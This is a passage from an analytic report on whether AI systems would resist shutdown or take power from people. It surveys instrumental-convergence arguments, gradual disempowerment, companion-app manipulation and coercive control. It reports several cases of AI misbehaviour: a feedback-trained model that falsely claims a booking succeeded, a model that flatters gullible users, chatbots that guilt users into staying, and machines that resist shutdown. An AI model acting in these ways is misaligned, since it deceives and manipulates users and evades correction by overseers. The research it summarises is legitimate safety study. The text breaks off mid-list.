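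Thorstad's remaining objection is that a machine acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. There are two ways to assign those numbers, and robbery has the higher value in one of them. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime has the highest value in 18 of the 24 possible assignments. The share favouring crime has risen from a half to three quarters, but the old lady is as safe with him as before because his actual values still favour helping her.

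The shuffles would matter if Thorstad could easily have ended up with one of them. He thinks this isn't true of him and needn't be true of a machine that can learn values from reasonably good training. The 2024 version adds that a theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers can show at most that they should use some judgement.

Krakovna and Kramar's argument about trained agents partly answers this, because it considers only goals that fit an agent's training. Training may settle how a machine values familiar situations but leave open how it values new ones, including an attempt to shut it down. Thorstad expects this gap to narrow as systems train on a wider range of situations. How far it narrows depends on the system, so we can't work it out by counting possible goals.

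### What training rewards and what it produces

Clark treats Turner's later warning about reward as a general caution against drawing conclusions about trained systems from results about optimal ones, and notes that this caution applies to Turner's own theorem. The 2022 extension by Turner and Tadepalli also describes tendencies across a family of goals rather than facts about any particular agent.

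For example, a paddock machine that has only learned a habit of running the tractor at dusk may keep doing so without ever looking for the farmer's switch, even if disabling the switch would earn more reward than anything it has tried. An optimal policy would disable the switch if that were the best option available.

This view weakens one reason to expect machines to remove resisters, but it doesn't show that trained machines are safe. Training could also produce a system that searches for high-scoring plans, and a system that acts from habit can still do harm.

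An essay published by Human Progress suggests that designers can avoid the problem by choosing the right kind of goal. A chess program will not resist someone who unplugs it just before checkmate, because its goal is confined to the game. The essay recommends giving more capable systems goals that apply only while they are running and remain subject to further instructions. It also suggests setting the reward to zero if the system resists shutdown.

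The chess program shows that a machine can pursue a goal skilfully without any concern about staying on. The proposed rule is less reliable, because training has to instil it and it penalises only what counts as resistance. For example, a machine that sends the farmer false readings of a calm herd makes shutdown less likely without resisting it.

### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants Bostrom more than Thorstad does. He supposes that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what the agent would then tend to choose. He gives each possible outcome a number for how well it satisfies those desires. He assumes that, before the draw, every outcome has the same expected number, that each number is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it, and that the numbers are independent of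 one another.

In any single choice between two acts, this agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one protects its life and the other ends it. Gallow finds three biases when the agent has more than two acts to choose from or faces a series of choices.

The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts each have a guaranteed result, and a third is a coin toss between two other results. The value of the coin toss is the average of the values of its two results, so it is less often extreme and less often the highest of the three. If the values of the results are normally distributed, the agent picks each of the first two acts about 35 per cent of the time and the coin toss about 30 per cent.

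Agents are also biased towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose a game offers ten prizes, one a day, and ends when the agent takes one. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being the agent's favourite, so nine times in ten the agent waits.

Finally, the agent tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and choose freely between *a* and *b*, or change them and then certainly choose *a*. Keeping them gives two chances of a high value, while changing them gives one. If the values of these three possible outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two times in three.

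Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or better thinking. An agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by hoarding resources first. Some people reply that pursuing such things would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks minor is already a claim about the superintelligence's desires.

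The bias towards later choices doesn't always favour survival, even though a dead agent makes no choices. Gallow's counterexample is a game of Russian roulette. The agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger and run a one in six risk of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so, other things being equal, the agent is much more likely to do that than to play safe. Gallow's bias leads to much the same conclusion as the shutdown theorem when staying on opens up many outcomes and shutdown allows only one, but decisions about survival don't always have that structure.

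None of the biases clearly favours eliminating people. A world without people might be more predictable, but trying to eliminate them might not be, because the result would depend on how they responded. Such a world might also offer the agent fewer choices, since people's decisions often force it to make decisions of its own. The agent's bias towards keeping its desires is more worrying, because people could switch the agent off to change those desires. Gallow accepts that this could make it resist, but people might also help it get what it wants. He adds that a bias can make an outcome more likely without making it likely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500 million than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

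*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a third philosopher, challenges the bias towards keeping desires. It argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because abandoning a goal isn't a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has. This may not undermine Gallow's result, though, because his agent compares the two futures before any change takes place and judges both by its present desires.

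A reader of a draft of Gallow's paper objected that most random agents would gain control early and use it later. Gallow replied that two of the biases he describes have opposite effects here, because plans that begin by gaining power are more numerous but also less predictable. He had no idea which bias would be stronger. He also stressed his result that any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred. This result doesn't answer the objection, because most of the plans that turn out best could still share a first step. In the prize game, any two prizes are equally likely to be preferred, and nine agents in ten still wait on the first day.

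The assumption that how much an agent values one outcome reveals nothing about how much it values another is also doubtful. For example, an agent that wants paperclips will value a million of them almost exactly as much as a million and one.

Clark replies that his own argument does not depend on drawing a machine's desires at random. He points out that Gallow finds the two biases the argument uses, towards keeping desires and towards having choices later, and he says that the need to survive comes from the goal itself. But he concedes that knowing the direction of a bias without its size shows only that a machine has an incentive, which is not enough to predict what it will do. Whether a machine acts on that incentive, by removing people or in some milder way, still depends on what it would lose or risk by doing so.

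### Options that power cannot rank

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by Christian Tarsney, takes a position between the two sides. Tarsney's agent goes through a series of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. Each plan gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

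The agent gives each outcome a value from 0 to 1 and maximises expected value. Tarsney assumes that these values are random, that no outcome is more likely than another to be valued highly, that any set of values is possible, and that the agent almost certainly doesn't value all outcomes equally. He then compares positions in four ways.

| What the more powerful position offers | How a random agent chooses |
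|---|---|
| All the lotteries of the weaker position, and more | More likely to take the stronger position |
| All the lotteries of the weaker position, with room to go further in every direction | Almost certain to take it |
| The same as the first row, but only after swapping the labels of some outcomes | At least as likely to take it as not |
| The same as the second row, but only after swapping labels | More likely to take it |

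This supports part of Bostrom's list. Free information never shrinks the range of lotteries available to an agent, because the agent can ignore it. Money or energy may widen the range in every direction, though Tarsney admits that this is quite idealised. An agent that can widen its range in every direction will even accept a small risk to do so.

Tarsney also finds support for survival, but Gallow does not. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and Tarsney supposes that a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. Gallow allows the agent to care about the difference between being dead and being alive but idle. If it does, staying alive no longer offers everything that death does, and the comparison fails. Much of the disagreement about survival comes from how finely each divides outcomes.

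Real choices usually close off some possibilities and open others, so these comparisons rarely apply exactly. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can cover all the remaining cases and still predict what random agents prefer. An example shows why. Cattle can leave a yard by three gates. In one position, a machine can shut one gate, and the herd then leaves by either of the others with equal probability. In another, it can put feed outside one gate, and the herd then has a 60 per cent chance of leaving by that gate and a 20 per cent chance of leaving by each of the others. These percentages come from Tarsney's proof for three outcomes.

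| What the machine values | Expected value if it can shut a gate | Expected value if it can place feed |
|---|---|---|
| Any gate except one | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Only one gate | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A machine whose goal is to keep the herd away from one gate would rather be able to shut that gate, while one whose goal is to get the herd to use a particular gate would rather have the feed. If we know only that the machine's goal might involve any of the gates, we can't tell which of these goals it has. Neither option gives the machine more power in a way that lets us predict which it will choose.

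A more specific assumption would restore the prediction. If the values of the three gates are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the machine prefers to shut a gate two times in three. Tarsney notes that exact predictions generally need exact assumptions about where an agent's goals come from.

The example is also relevant to how a machine might treat people who resist it. Shutting a gate is more like removing their ability to resist, while placing feed is more like bargaining with them. A machine that would accept nearly any outcome except shutdown benefits most from the power to prevent shutdown, so it has a particular interest in making someone unable to act. A machine with a single ambitious target also seeks power, but it may do better by winning cooperation and has no particular interest in making anyone unable to act.

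An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when near-absolute power is within reach. Either machine would score 1.0 if it could send the herd through any gate with certainty. The machine that wants only one gate scores 0.6 by placing feed, so it would accept almost a 40 per cent risk of scoring nothing for a chance of full control. The machine that dislikes one gate can already shut it and score 1.0, so it would accept no risk. Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless their other prospects are already very good or the attempt is very costly. In a world of many competing powers, like today's, he thinks convergence may be of fairly little use in predicting what an agent will do.

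He also writes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. In a reply to critics of their work on AI risk, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still hold that convergence suggests AI systems will seek power and self-preservation.

Tarsney's results assume that an agent judges its actions only by their outcomes. An agent might instead dislike the act of seizing power, whatever its outcome, much as Thorstad dislikes robbery, and then no form of power would be certain to attract it. Tarsney thinks the weaker tendencies could survive, because someone who knows nothing about an agent should consider an attraction to power as likely as an aversion. But the two are no longer equally likely if designers can reliably train an aversion into a machine.

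An agent can gain power without taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any one of them could get whatever toppings they asked for, so all of them have absolute power over the pizza at once. He expects power to become at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves open when disempowering others becomes a convergent goal. If the farmer and the machine want the herd to leave by different gates, they can't both be sure of getting their way. The machine can have full control only if the farmer can't stop it or chooses not to.

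## The view that resistance can disappear without any machine aiming at it

A farmer can lose her say over a herd even if no machine tries to take it from her. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people in general could lose influence in a similar way as economies, states and cultures come to depend on them less, even if every machine does what its owner asks. Clark thinks a single machine pursuing human welfare could bring about much the same result, but the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* requires only ordinary competition.

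Institutions respond to people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because institutions can't run without people. In the United States, consumers account for around 70 per cent of all spending, and pay for work has stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

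### How a state could stop needing its citizens

Suppose a state collects 100 units of revenue, 80 of them from taxes on people's work and spending (the numbers are invented). If a tenth of the workforce goes on strike, the state loses about 8 units, so ministers have a reason to listen. Firms then replace most of their staff with AI systems, which are cheaper and faster. Revenue stays at 100 units, but only 10 now come from people. The same strike now costs the state 1 unit and employers barely notice it, even though the right to strike is unchanged and nobody has threatened a striker.

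Governments also depend on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce that need, and might let a state break up a protest before it grew large enough to matter.

Elections could continue throughout. But ministers might come to rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means, and the results could become too complicated for voters to criticise. Governments could also ignore election results more easily. Doing so today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and mutiny, but these would then do a government less harm.

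The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and needs little tax from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such states can act more independently of their people. The comparison gives the view some support, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a change in revenue alone evidently doesn't determine whether a state stays answerable to its people.

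Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to keep moving in this direction because those that hold back risk losing ground to competitors. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a state may fall behind its rivals in the same way. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Human deliberation then looks like a bottleneck, and institutions have a reason to cut it out.

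Some motives for replacing people with machines are less innocent. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials won't build their own power bases or object on principle if rulers can control them. A ruler who replaces police officers with machines because officers sometimes refuse orders is removing resistance on purpose, even though the machines have no such aim.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the seemingly obvious remedy of taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income would shift the burden onto the state. Citizens could still buy things, but they would rely for their income on a state that no longer needed them. In the worst case, the paper compares people to cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the systems that feed them.

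### Help that narrows people's choices

People might also lose control to machines that help them. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) consider systems that do what their users intend, tell the truth, and don't coerce anyone or seek power. They worry that a user's intentions depend partly on her dealings with the system.

For example, a farmer might ask a machine every morning which field to graze. The east field happens to do well in the first few weeks, so the machine recommends it more often and she stops thinking about the others. Years later she is still free to reject the advice, but she no longer knows what the west field could support, so she has little to replace it with.

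Mitelut and colleagues simulated simple learners that took recommendations from a machine, and found that chance biases could grow in undesirable ways. When the machine could also affect the learners' values, their goals changed drastically, even though its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than others. The simulations show that this process is possible, but they can't show how fast it would happen in people, who, unlike these learners, get bored, argue with friends and sometimes reject advice out of spite.

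The paper also claims that reducing people's agency eventually becomes the simplest way to satisfy them. This is closer to the first view than it looks, because if a machine narrows someone's wants to make them easier to satisfy, the narrowing is a means of raising its score, not a side effect.

Mitelut and colleagues recommend scoring the preservation of agency separately from everything else, and putting hard limits on a system's influence over values. They add that AI systems, rather than people, will increasingly have to judge whether agency is being preserved, so protecting people's control would mean handing AI another decision.

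Helping one person can also take power from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports experiments in small simulated worlds where an assistant helps a user while a bystander shares the space. The assistant's objective never referred to the bystander, but it greatly affected how often the bystander lost power. Once the assistant could intervene directly, this happened in 96 per cent of the generated worlds if the assistant worked out the user's goal and pursued it, and in 27 per cent if it tried to widen the user's options instead.

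How serious such losses are depends on what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires being able to change one's goals and having a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. It also requires enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate systems whose goals fit one's own. In the example of the state, incomprehensible laws damage the citizens' sensing, and the failed strike shows that they no longer have enough capacity.

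Control comes in degrees on this account, and whether it has been lost depends on whose control is meant and at what level. The farmer may no longer control which field the herd grazes but still decide whether to keep cattle. Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. If two trading programs disrupt each other and food deliveries stop, shoppers lose control of their dinner and neither program gains it. This definition is very broad. A drought can take away a farmer's control in the same sense, so people's loss of control is little evidence that a machine overcame them.

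### How selection can wear down refusal

Suppose 1 per cent of a chat app's replies to "goodbye" hint at a secret. Every week, the software adjusts how often it uses each reply in proportion to how long users stay afterwards. If people stay twice as long after a hint, the ratio of hints to ordinary replies doubles every week, rising from 1 to 99 at the start to 128 to 99 after seven weeks. After ten weeks, hints make up about 91 per cent of the replies.

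The numbers are invented, but the process needs only a list of replies and a list of times. The software doesn't represent a user's wish to leave, so it cannot treat that wish as an obstacle, yet the replies that weaken her refusal become more common.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found such replies in popular apps that offer chatbots as friends or partners. They held 200 short conversations on each of six apps, using GPT-4o to write the user's side. After four exchanges they sent a goodbye, and two of the researchers judged whether the reply was emotionally manipulative. They judged that 59 per cent of replies were manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent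 excludes Flourish, and the share across all 1,200 replies is 31 per cent.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The bot answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies, or in a plainer farewell, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

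| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Average stay afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
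| Pretends to hold the user back by the arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |

All five replies kept people longer than the ordinary farewell did. The hint worked mainly by making people curious, while the other replies tended to provoke anger, which led people to write more. Enjoyment didn't explain any of these effects. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one.

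These effects are real but small, and the replies delayed people without taking away their ability to leave. The participants said goodbye because the experimenters told them to, and they had a prominent button for ending the conversation. Even the hint added less than a minute and a half on average. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people kept writing, and about three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving.

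The last column of the table matters most for the argument about selection. An app that selected replies only for the time users spent on it would favour both the hint and the grabbed arm. If it also selected against losing users, it would tend to drop the grabbed arm, which made people want to quit, but it could keep the hint, which had no detectable effect on that. This selection would remove the tactics that people recognise as coercive and leave the ones they hardly mind.

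De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether these replies came from training, developers' instructions or something else, so selection may not have produced them. A developer who told the bot to keep people talking would have aimed at the result quite directly. The audit therefore shows that these apps pressure users who refuse, but not that the pressure arose without anyone intending it.

### Training on approval

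Experiments that train a model from a known starting point can provide more evidence about origins. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model to make approved replies more likely, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

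In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the model admitted it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the first model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of travelling instead. It had found another way to avoid a bad rating, much as the paddock machine switches to disposal when its designers forbid only the collars.

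In another setting, which imitated therapy, Williams and colleagues made 2 per cent of the users gullible and willing to approve of replies that encouraged their harmful habits. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged their habits, while giving the other users sound advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change. Safety examples had little effect on the behaviour, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data.

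Nobody gave the model a goal of overcoming users' judgement, so the experiment supports the claim that selection is enough to start the process. It doesn't show that the finished model had no such aim. When the researchers let the model reason in writing before it replied, it often showed a willingness to deceive users, supposedly for their own good. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Still, selection without an aim could produce a machine that has one, in which case the structural view and the first view would both apply.

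The experiment used an earlier generation of models, although Williams and colleagues saw similar effects in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers also simulated the users and designed them to reward bad behaviour.

Later evidence from real users is related but isn't a replication. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements or lead her to act against her values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average.

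Such conversations also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who gave ratings might explain that. The higher approval is more relevant here, because it means training on ratings could favour disempowering replies. A model that Anthropic had trained to judge replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. The study is not an entirely independent test of the wider theory, because two of Sharma's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

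### Harm or choice

If people like these conversations, they may be choosing to hand over decisions they would rather not make. Sharma and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They define a person as disempowered only if her beliefs become inaccurate or her judgements and actions stop reflecting her own values, so deference alone does not count. They point out that someone who can use satellite navigation loses little by being unable to steer by the stars.

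Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them, and said that the words weren't really theirs. But regret is only a partial guide, because the people whose judgement has changed most may be the least likely to feel it.

People's choice to use machines is a weaker defence of what might happen to states. A worker can choose to let a machine write her letters, and a firm can choose to replace her, but neither chooses whether the government still needs taxpayers. That results from millions of such decisions, and a person who dislikes the result can't undo it by writing her own letters. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might be rich and comfortable in such a world. Anyone who thinks comfort is enough will see little harm in it until the comfort stops, and people would then have few means of getting it back.

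### Whether institutions can correct the drift

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In his reading, they include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. He thinks this treats technology as the main force in history and people as bystanders, whereas past inventions have provoked movements, counter-movements and changes of course.

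People who expect to lose their influence may act long before they lose it, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička doesn't find this especially reassuring, because he thinks the reaction could cause a major social rupture.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss countermeasures, including compulsory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and norms against excessive automation. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because firms gain more by evading a rule the more it costs them, and countries that give up the economic benefits of AI may fall behind countries that don't. They believe people can still intervene, but nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

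Jedlička's objection makes a steady decline less likely, but its force depends on when people react. In the invented state, strikers could inflict 8 units of loss on the government at the start and only 1 at the end. A movement that began early could perhaps secure rules that preserved its leverage, but one that waited until most people felt the loss would have much less to bargain with.

### Whether this is coercion

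The strikers in the example face no threat, and their refusal to work simply no longer has any effect. The outcome resembles removal of resistance, but nobody need have chosen it as a response to them. Calling it coercion would blur the difference between deliberately blocking people's resistance and making it ineffective through changes made for other reasons.

The companion apps are closer to manipulation. A chatbot can pretend to grab a user's arm, but it can't physically hold anyone. Of the categories Chin and colleagues report from earlier work by Bales, the structural cases best fit incapacitation, in which AI systems undermine people's power to get what they want. Bales distinguishes this from domination, in which the systems actively exercise power over people.

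Structural loss of resistance involves no coercion itself, but it can make later coercion by humans or machines easier. If citizens live on payments from a state that doesn't need their work, an official can threaten to stop the payments, and the citizens have little to threaten in return.

### Predictions that set this view apart

Thorstad's argument implies that machines with reasonably good values will mostly leave people's power alone. The structural view predicts that people could lose influence even to such machines, because owners would still have a reason to replace workers with them. Fixing or switching off one machine would do little good if a competitor's machine took over its work.

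This view also predicts where people will lose influence first. Strikes should weaken most in occupations where machines can do the work, while workers who use the same AI model as an assistant could keep their leverage. Competition should speed up the loss, whereas Omohundro's argument about self-protection applies just as much to a machine with no competitors.

A companion app developer could test whether selection alone produced the hints by selecting replies for how users felt about the conversation a week later, instead of for time spent. If it did, the hints should become rarer wherever users came to resent them. A machine that had acquired a goal of keeping people talking might look for a less noticeable way to do it.

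Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, along with the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These measures would show how far machines had replaced people, but researchers would also need to measure whether strikes and votes still changed what firms and governments did. If people's share of income fell a long way and stayed low while their strikes and votes worked as well as before, that would be strong evidence against the structural view.

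## What coercive control by a machine would require

Coercive control is a concept from research on partner abuse. Evan Stark, an American sociologist and forensic social worker, gave the most influential account of it in a 2007 book. He argued that police and courts misunderstood abuse because they looked for separate assaults. In his view, the abuser's main wrong is to take away his partner's liberty through a long pattern of acts that mostly look minor on their own.

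Stark and Hester (2019) describe in *Coercive Control* how badly the older approach fitted such cases. Hester found that more than 96 per cent of police calls about domestic abuse in Northumberland led to no conviction or punishment. Officers treated every call as a separate event, so a man was no more likely to face a criminal penalty after his fiftieth offence than after his first.

### The pattern and the English offence

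Stark divides the pattern into coercion and control, which together trap the victim. Coercion uses force or threats to get a particular response. *Economic deprivation and intimate partner violence in Germany* reports that Stark defines control as "structural forms of deprivation, exploitation, and command that compel obedience indirectly".

*Understanding Intimate Partner Violence* lists violence and intimidation as tactics of coercion, and isolation, deprivation, exploitation and microregulation (imposing detailed rules on daily life) as tactics of control. Abusers develop these tactics by trial and error, using what they know about the particular victim. Victims always resist in some way, so abusers have to keep using them.

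Coercive control can exist without physical violence. *Public Understanding of Coercive Control in Northern Ireland* includes among its examples credible threats, control of money, and rules about where a person may go and whom she may see. A machine without a body could in principle use all of these. Coercive control may not need an intimate relationship either. According to *The Measurement of Domestic Abuse*, Herman found that abused partners and hostages experience the same mixture of terror, isolation, enforced dependency and occasional reward.

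Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* made this conduct an offence in England and Wales, with a maximum sentence of five years. A person, A, commits the offence if four conditions hold:

- A controls or coerces another person, B, and does so "repeatedly or continuously".
- A and B have a personal connection, for example as partners, former partners or relatives.
- The behaviour has a serious effect on B. Either she fears violence on at least two occasions, or she suffers serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts her usual daily activities.
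- A knows or ought to know that it will have such an effect.

The statutory section doesn't define "controlling" or "coercive". Legal Feminist's *Identifying Coercive Control in the Courts* advises judges to assess the acts cumulatively and rarely in isolation. The accused has a defence if he believed he was acting in the other person's best interests and his behaviour was reasonable in all the circumstances, but not if it made that person fear violence.

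The original Act covered relatives and former partners only if they lived with the victim. A wider definition took effect on 5 April 2023 (Odysseos, 2023, *Controlling and Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*). Control can continue after a couple stops living together. Stark and Hester cite research in which over 90 per cent of women who left an abusive man suffered further abuse.

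Under section 76, a court could convict a man who used cameras and smart locks to control his partner, but it couldn't convict a machine, because a machine is neither a person nor anyone's relative. The wording is still useful for thinking about machines, because the offender doesn't have to intend the harm or even notice it. It is enough that he "ought to know" about it, meaning that a reasonable person with the same information would know. Under a 2018 Act in Scotland, the court considers what the offender could reasonably have understood, and the victim doesn't have to prove that she suffered harm.

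### Threats, offers and power

Philosophers have mostly studied single acts of coercion. In the most influential account, published in 1969, Robert Nozick holds that one person coerces another into not doing something if five conditions hold. She aims to stop him. She tells him that if he does it, she will impose a consequence that makes doing it worse for him than not doing it. He believes her. He doesn't do it, and part of his reason is to avoid the consequence. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* notes that critics dispute the requirement that he comply, since it means that a threat he defies doesn't coerce him.

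Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the situation it is compared with, called the baseline, as it did with the cow's extra feed. Nozick used the normal and expected course of events, but also considered what morality requires. In one of his examples, a drug dealer tells a regular customer that he will stop supplying him unless the customer beats someone up. This looks like a threat because the customer expected to get his drugs, but by a moral standard it looks like an offer because the dealer had no duty to supply him. Nozick calls it a threat because, where the two baselines differ, he uses the one the recipient would prefer.

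*Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, describes Harry Frankfurt's objection to the expected baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Alan Wertheimer therefore relied mainly on a moral baseline. He held that a proposal is coercive if it is wrongful and leaves the other person no reasonable choice but to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* adds that he thought several baselines were useful, depending on the purpose of the claim.

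Under Wertheimer's account, we can't tell whether a machine coerces people just by recording what it does to them, because the answer also depends on what they have a right to. For example, a machine that runs a town's only water supply and threatens to cut off a household is threatening something the household has a right to, while a machine that threatens to stop writing someone's birthday poems is probably not threatening anything that person has a right to.

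Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, argues that all such accounts concentrate on the pressure the target feels and neglect how the coercer became able to apply it. In Anderson's view, a coercer creates or exploits a large difference in power and uses it to restrict what someone else can do. Threats are one way to do this, and handcuffs and prison cells, which Nozick's account leaves out, are others. A law against murder is coercive on this view even if it never changes anyone's behaviour.

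Anderson answers the apparent problem of bluffs by arguing that a robber with a toy gun, who has no real power, exploits the reputation of people with real guns. He adds that such bluffs would stop working if too many robbers tried them. This reliance on reputation suggests a difficulty for new kinds of machine because, as Anderson observes, a threat based on unfamiliar abilities may not be believable, however frightened the target ought to be.

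Anderson uses "coercion" more broadly than this report, which counts a locked door as removal of resistance. But his account has a practical advantage when applied to machines, because investigators can often establish what a machine can cut off or lock more easily than how much pressure someone felt.

Anderson points out that both approaches treat coercion as something an agent does intentionally. If a machine has no intentions, it cannot be a coercer under either approach, although its operator might be one.

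### Domination by a friendly machine

Under Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, a machine could dominate people without ever threatening anyone. On his account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge them. A law that citizens can effectively contest therefore restricts them without dominating them.

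Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked that, if we were lucky, such machines might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that we would still be pets even if our owners were kind. A machine that interfered only for our own good would be a benevolent dictator, and we would be free only as long as the machine allowed it.

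Sparrow doesn't think it would be enough for the machine to consult people before it acted. Governments have to listen to citizens because citizens can ultimately overthrow them, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that people couldn't overthrow a superintelligent machine. The machine would also have to be *unable* to act against our interests, even if it never *wanted* to harm us. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, and fears that a machine with fixed motives might come to serve a mistaken idea of what our interests are.

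Sparrow also expects people to spend their lives trying to please the machine. Citizens pass Pettit's "eyeball test" for freedom if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow thinks humanity would fail it. He also thinks a real risk of creating superintelligence is a reason to reconsider AI research altogether.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument implies we should want God not to exist. A perfectly good God could still interfere in our choices, and we could neither control nor overthrow him. Anyone who would welcome such a God must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free.

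Luck imagines a future in which humanity becomes decadent and decides to wipe out alien civilisations to protect its own luxuries. A machine that can never act against our interests would let this happen, but one that can override us would prevent it. Luck thinks the future with the second machine is clearly better, even though that machine dominates us. He also cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have some dominating power over their children, since children couldn't get adequate care without it. We should want as much freedom as we can have while leaving room for someone to stop us for the right reasons.

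Luck's example is persuasive mainly because all of humanity is doing wrong in it. When only some people are doing wrong, contestable laws can restrain them without dominating anyone. His conclusion also requires a machine with very good judgement, and he isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would have it.

Neither side of this dispute shows that a machine would practise coercive control. Sparrow's friendly master makes no threats and isolates nobody, so it dominates people without coercing them. But it has the power coercive control requires, and Sparrow's argument gives people a reason to object to that power before the machine has misused it.

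### Seven requirements

Stark's account and the theories of coercion suggest seven conditions that would have to hold for a machine's conduct to count as coercive control. Some may require intention, meaning that the machine selects an act because of its effect on someone's choice. Others require understanding, meaning that the machine can predict what a person wants or fears in a situation it hasn't encountered before. Optimisation is enough for many of them, because training can produce the behaviour without intention or understanding.

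The machine needs a *lasting stake in compliance*. Its score must keep depending on what the person does, as an abuser keeps benefiting from a partner's money or housework. Optimisation is enough to create this stake. The machine no longer has it once it has finished its task or found a way to do it without the person.

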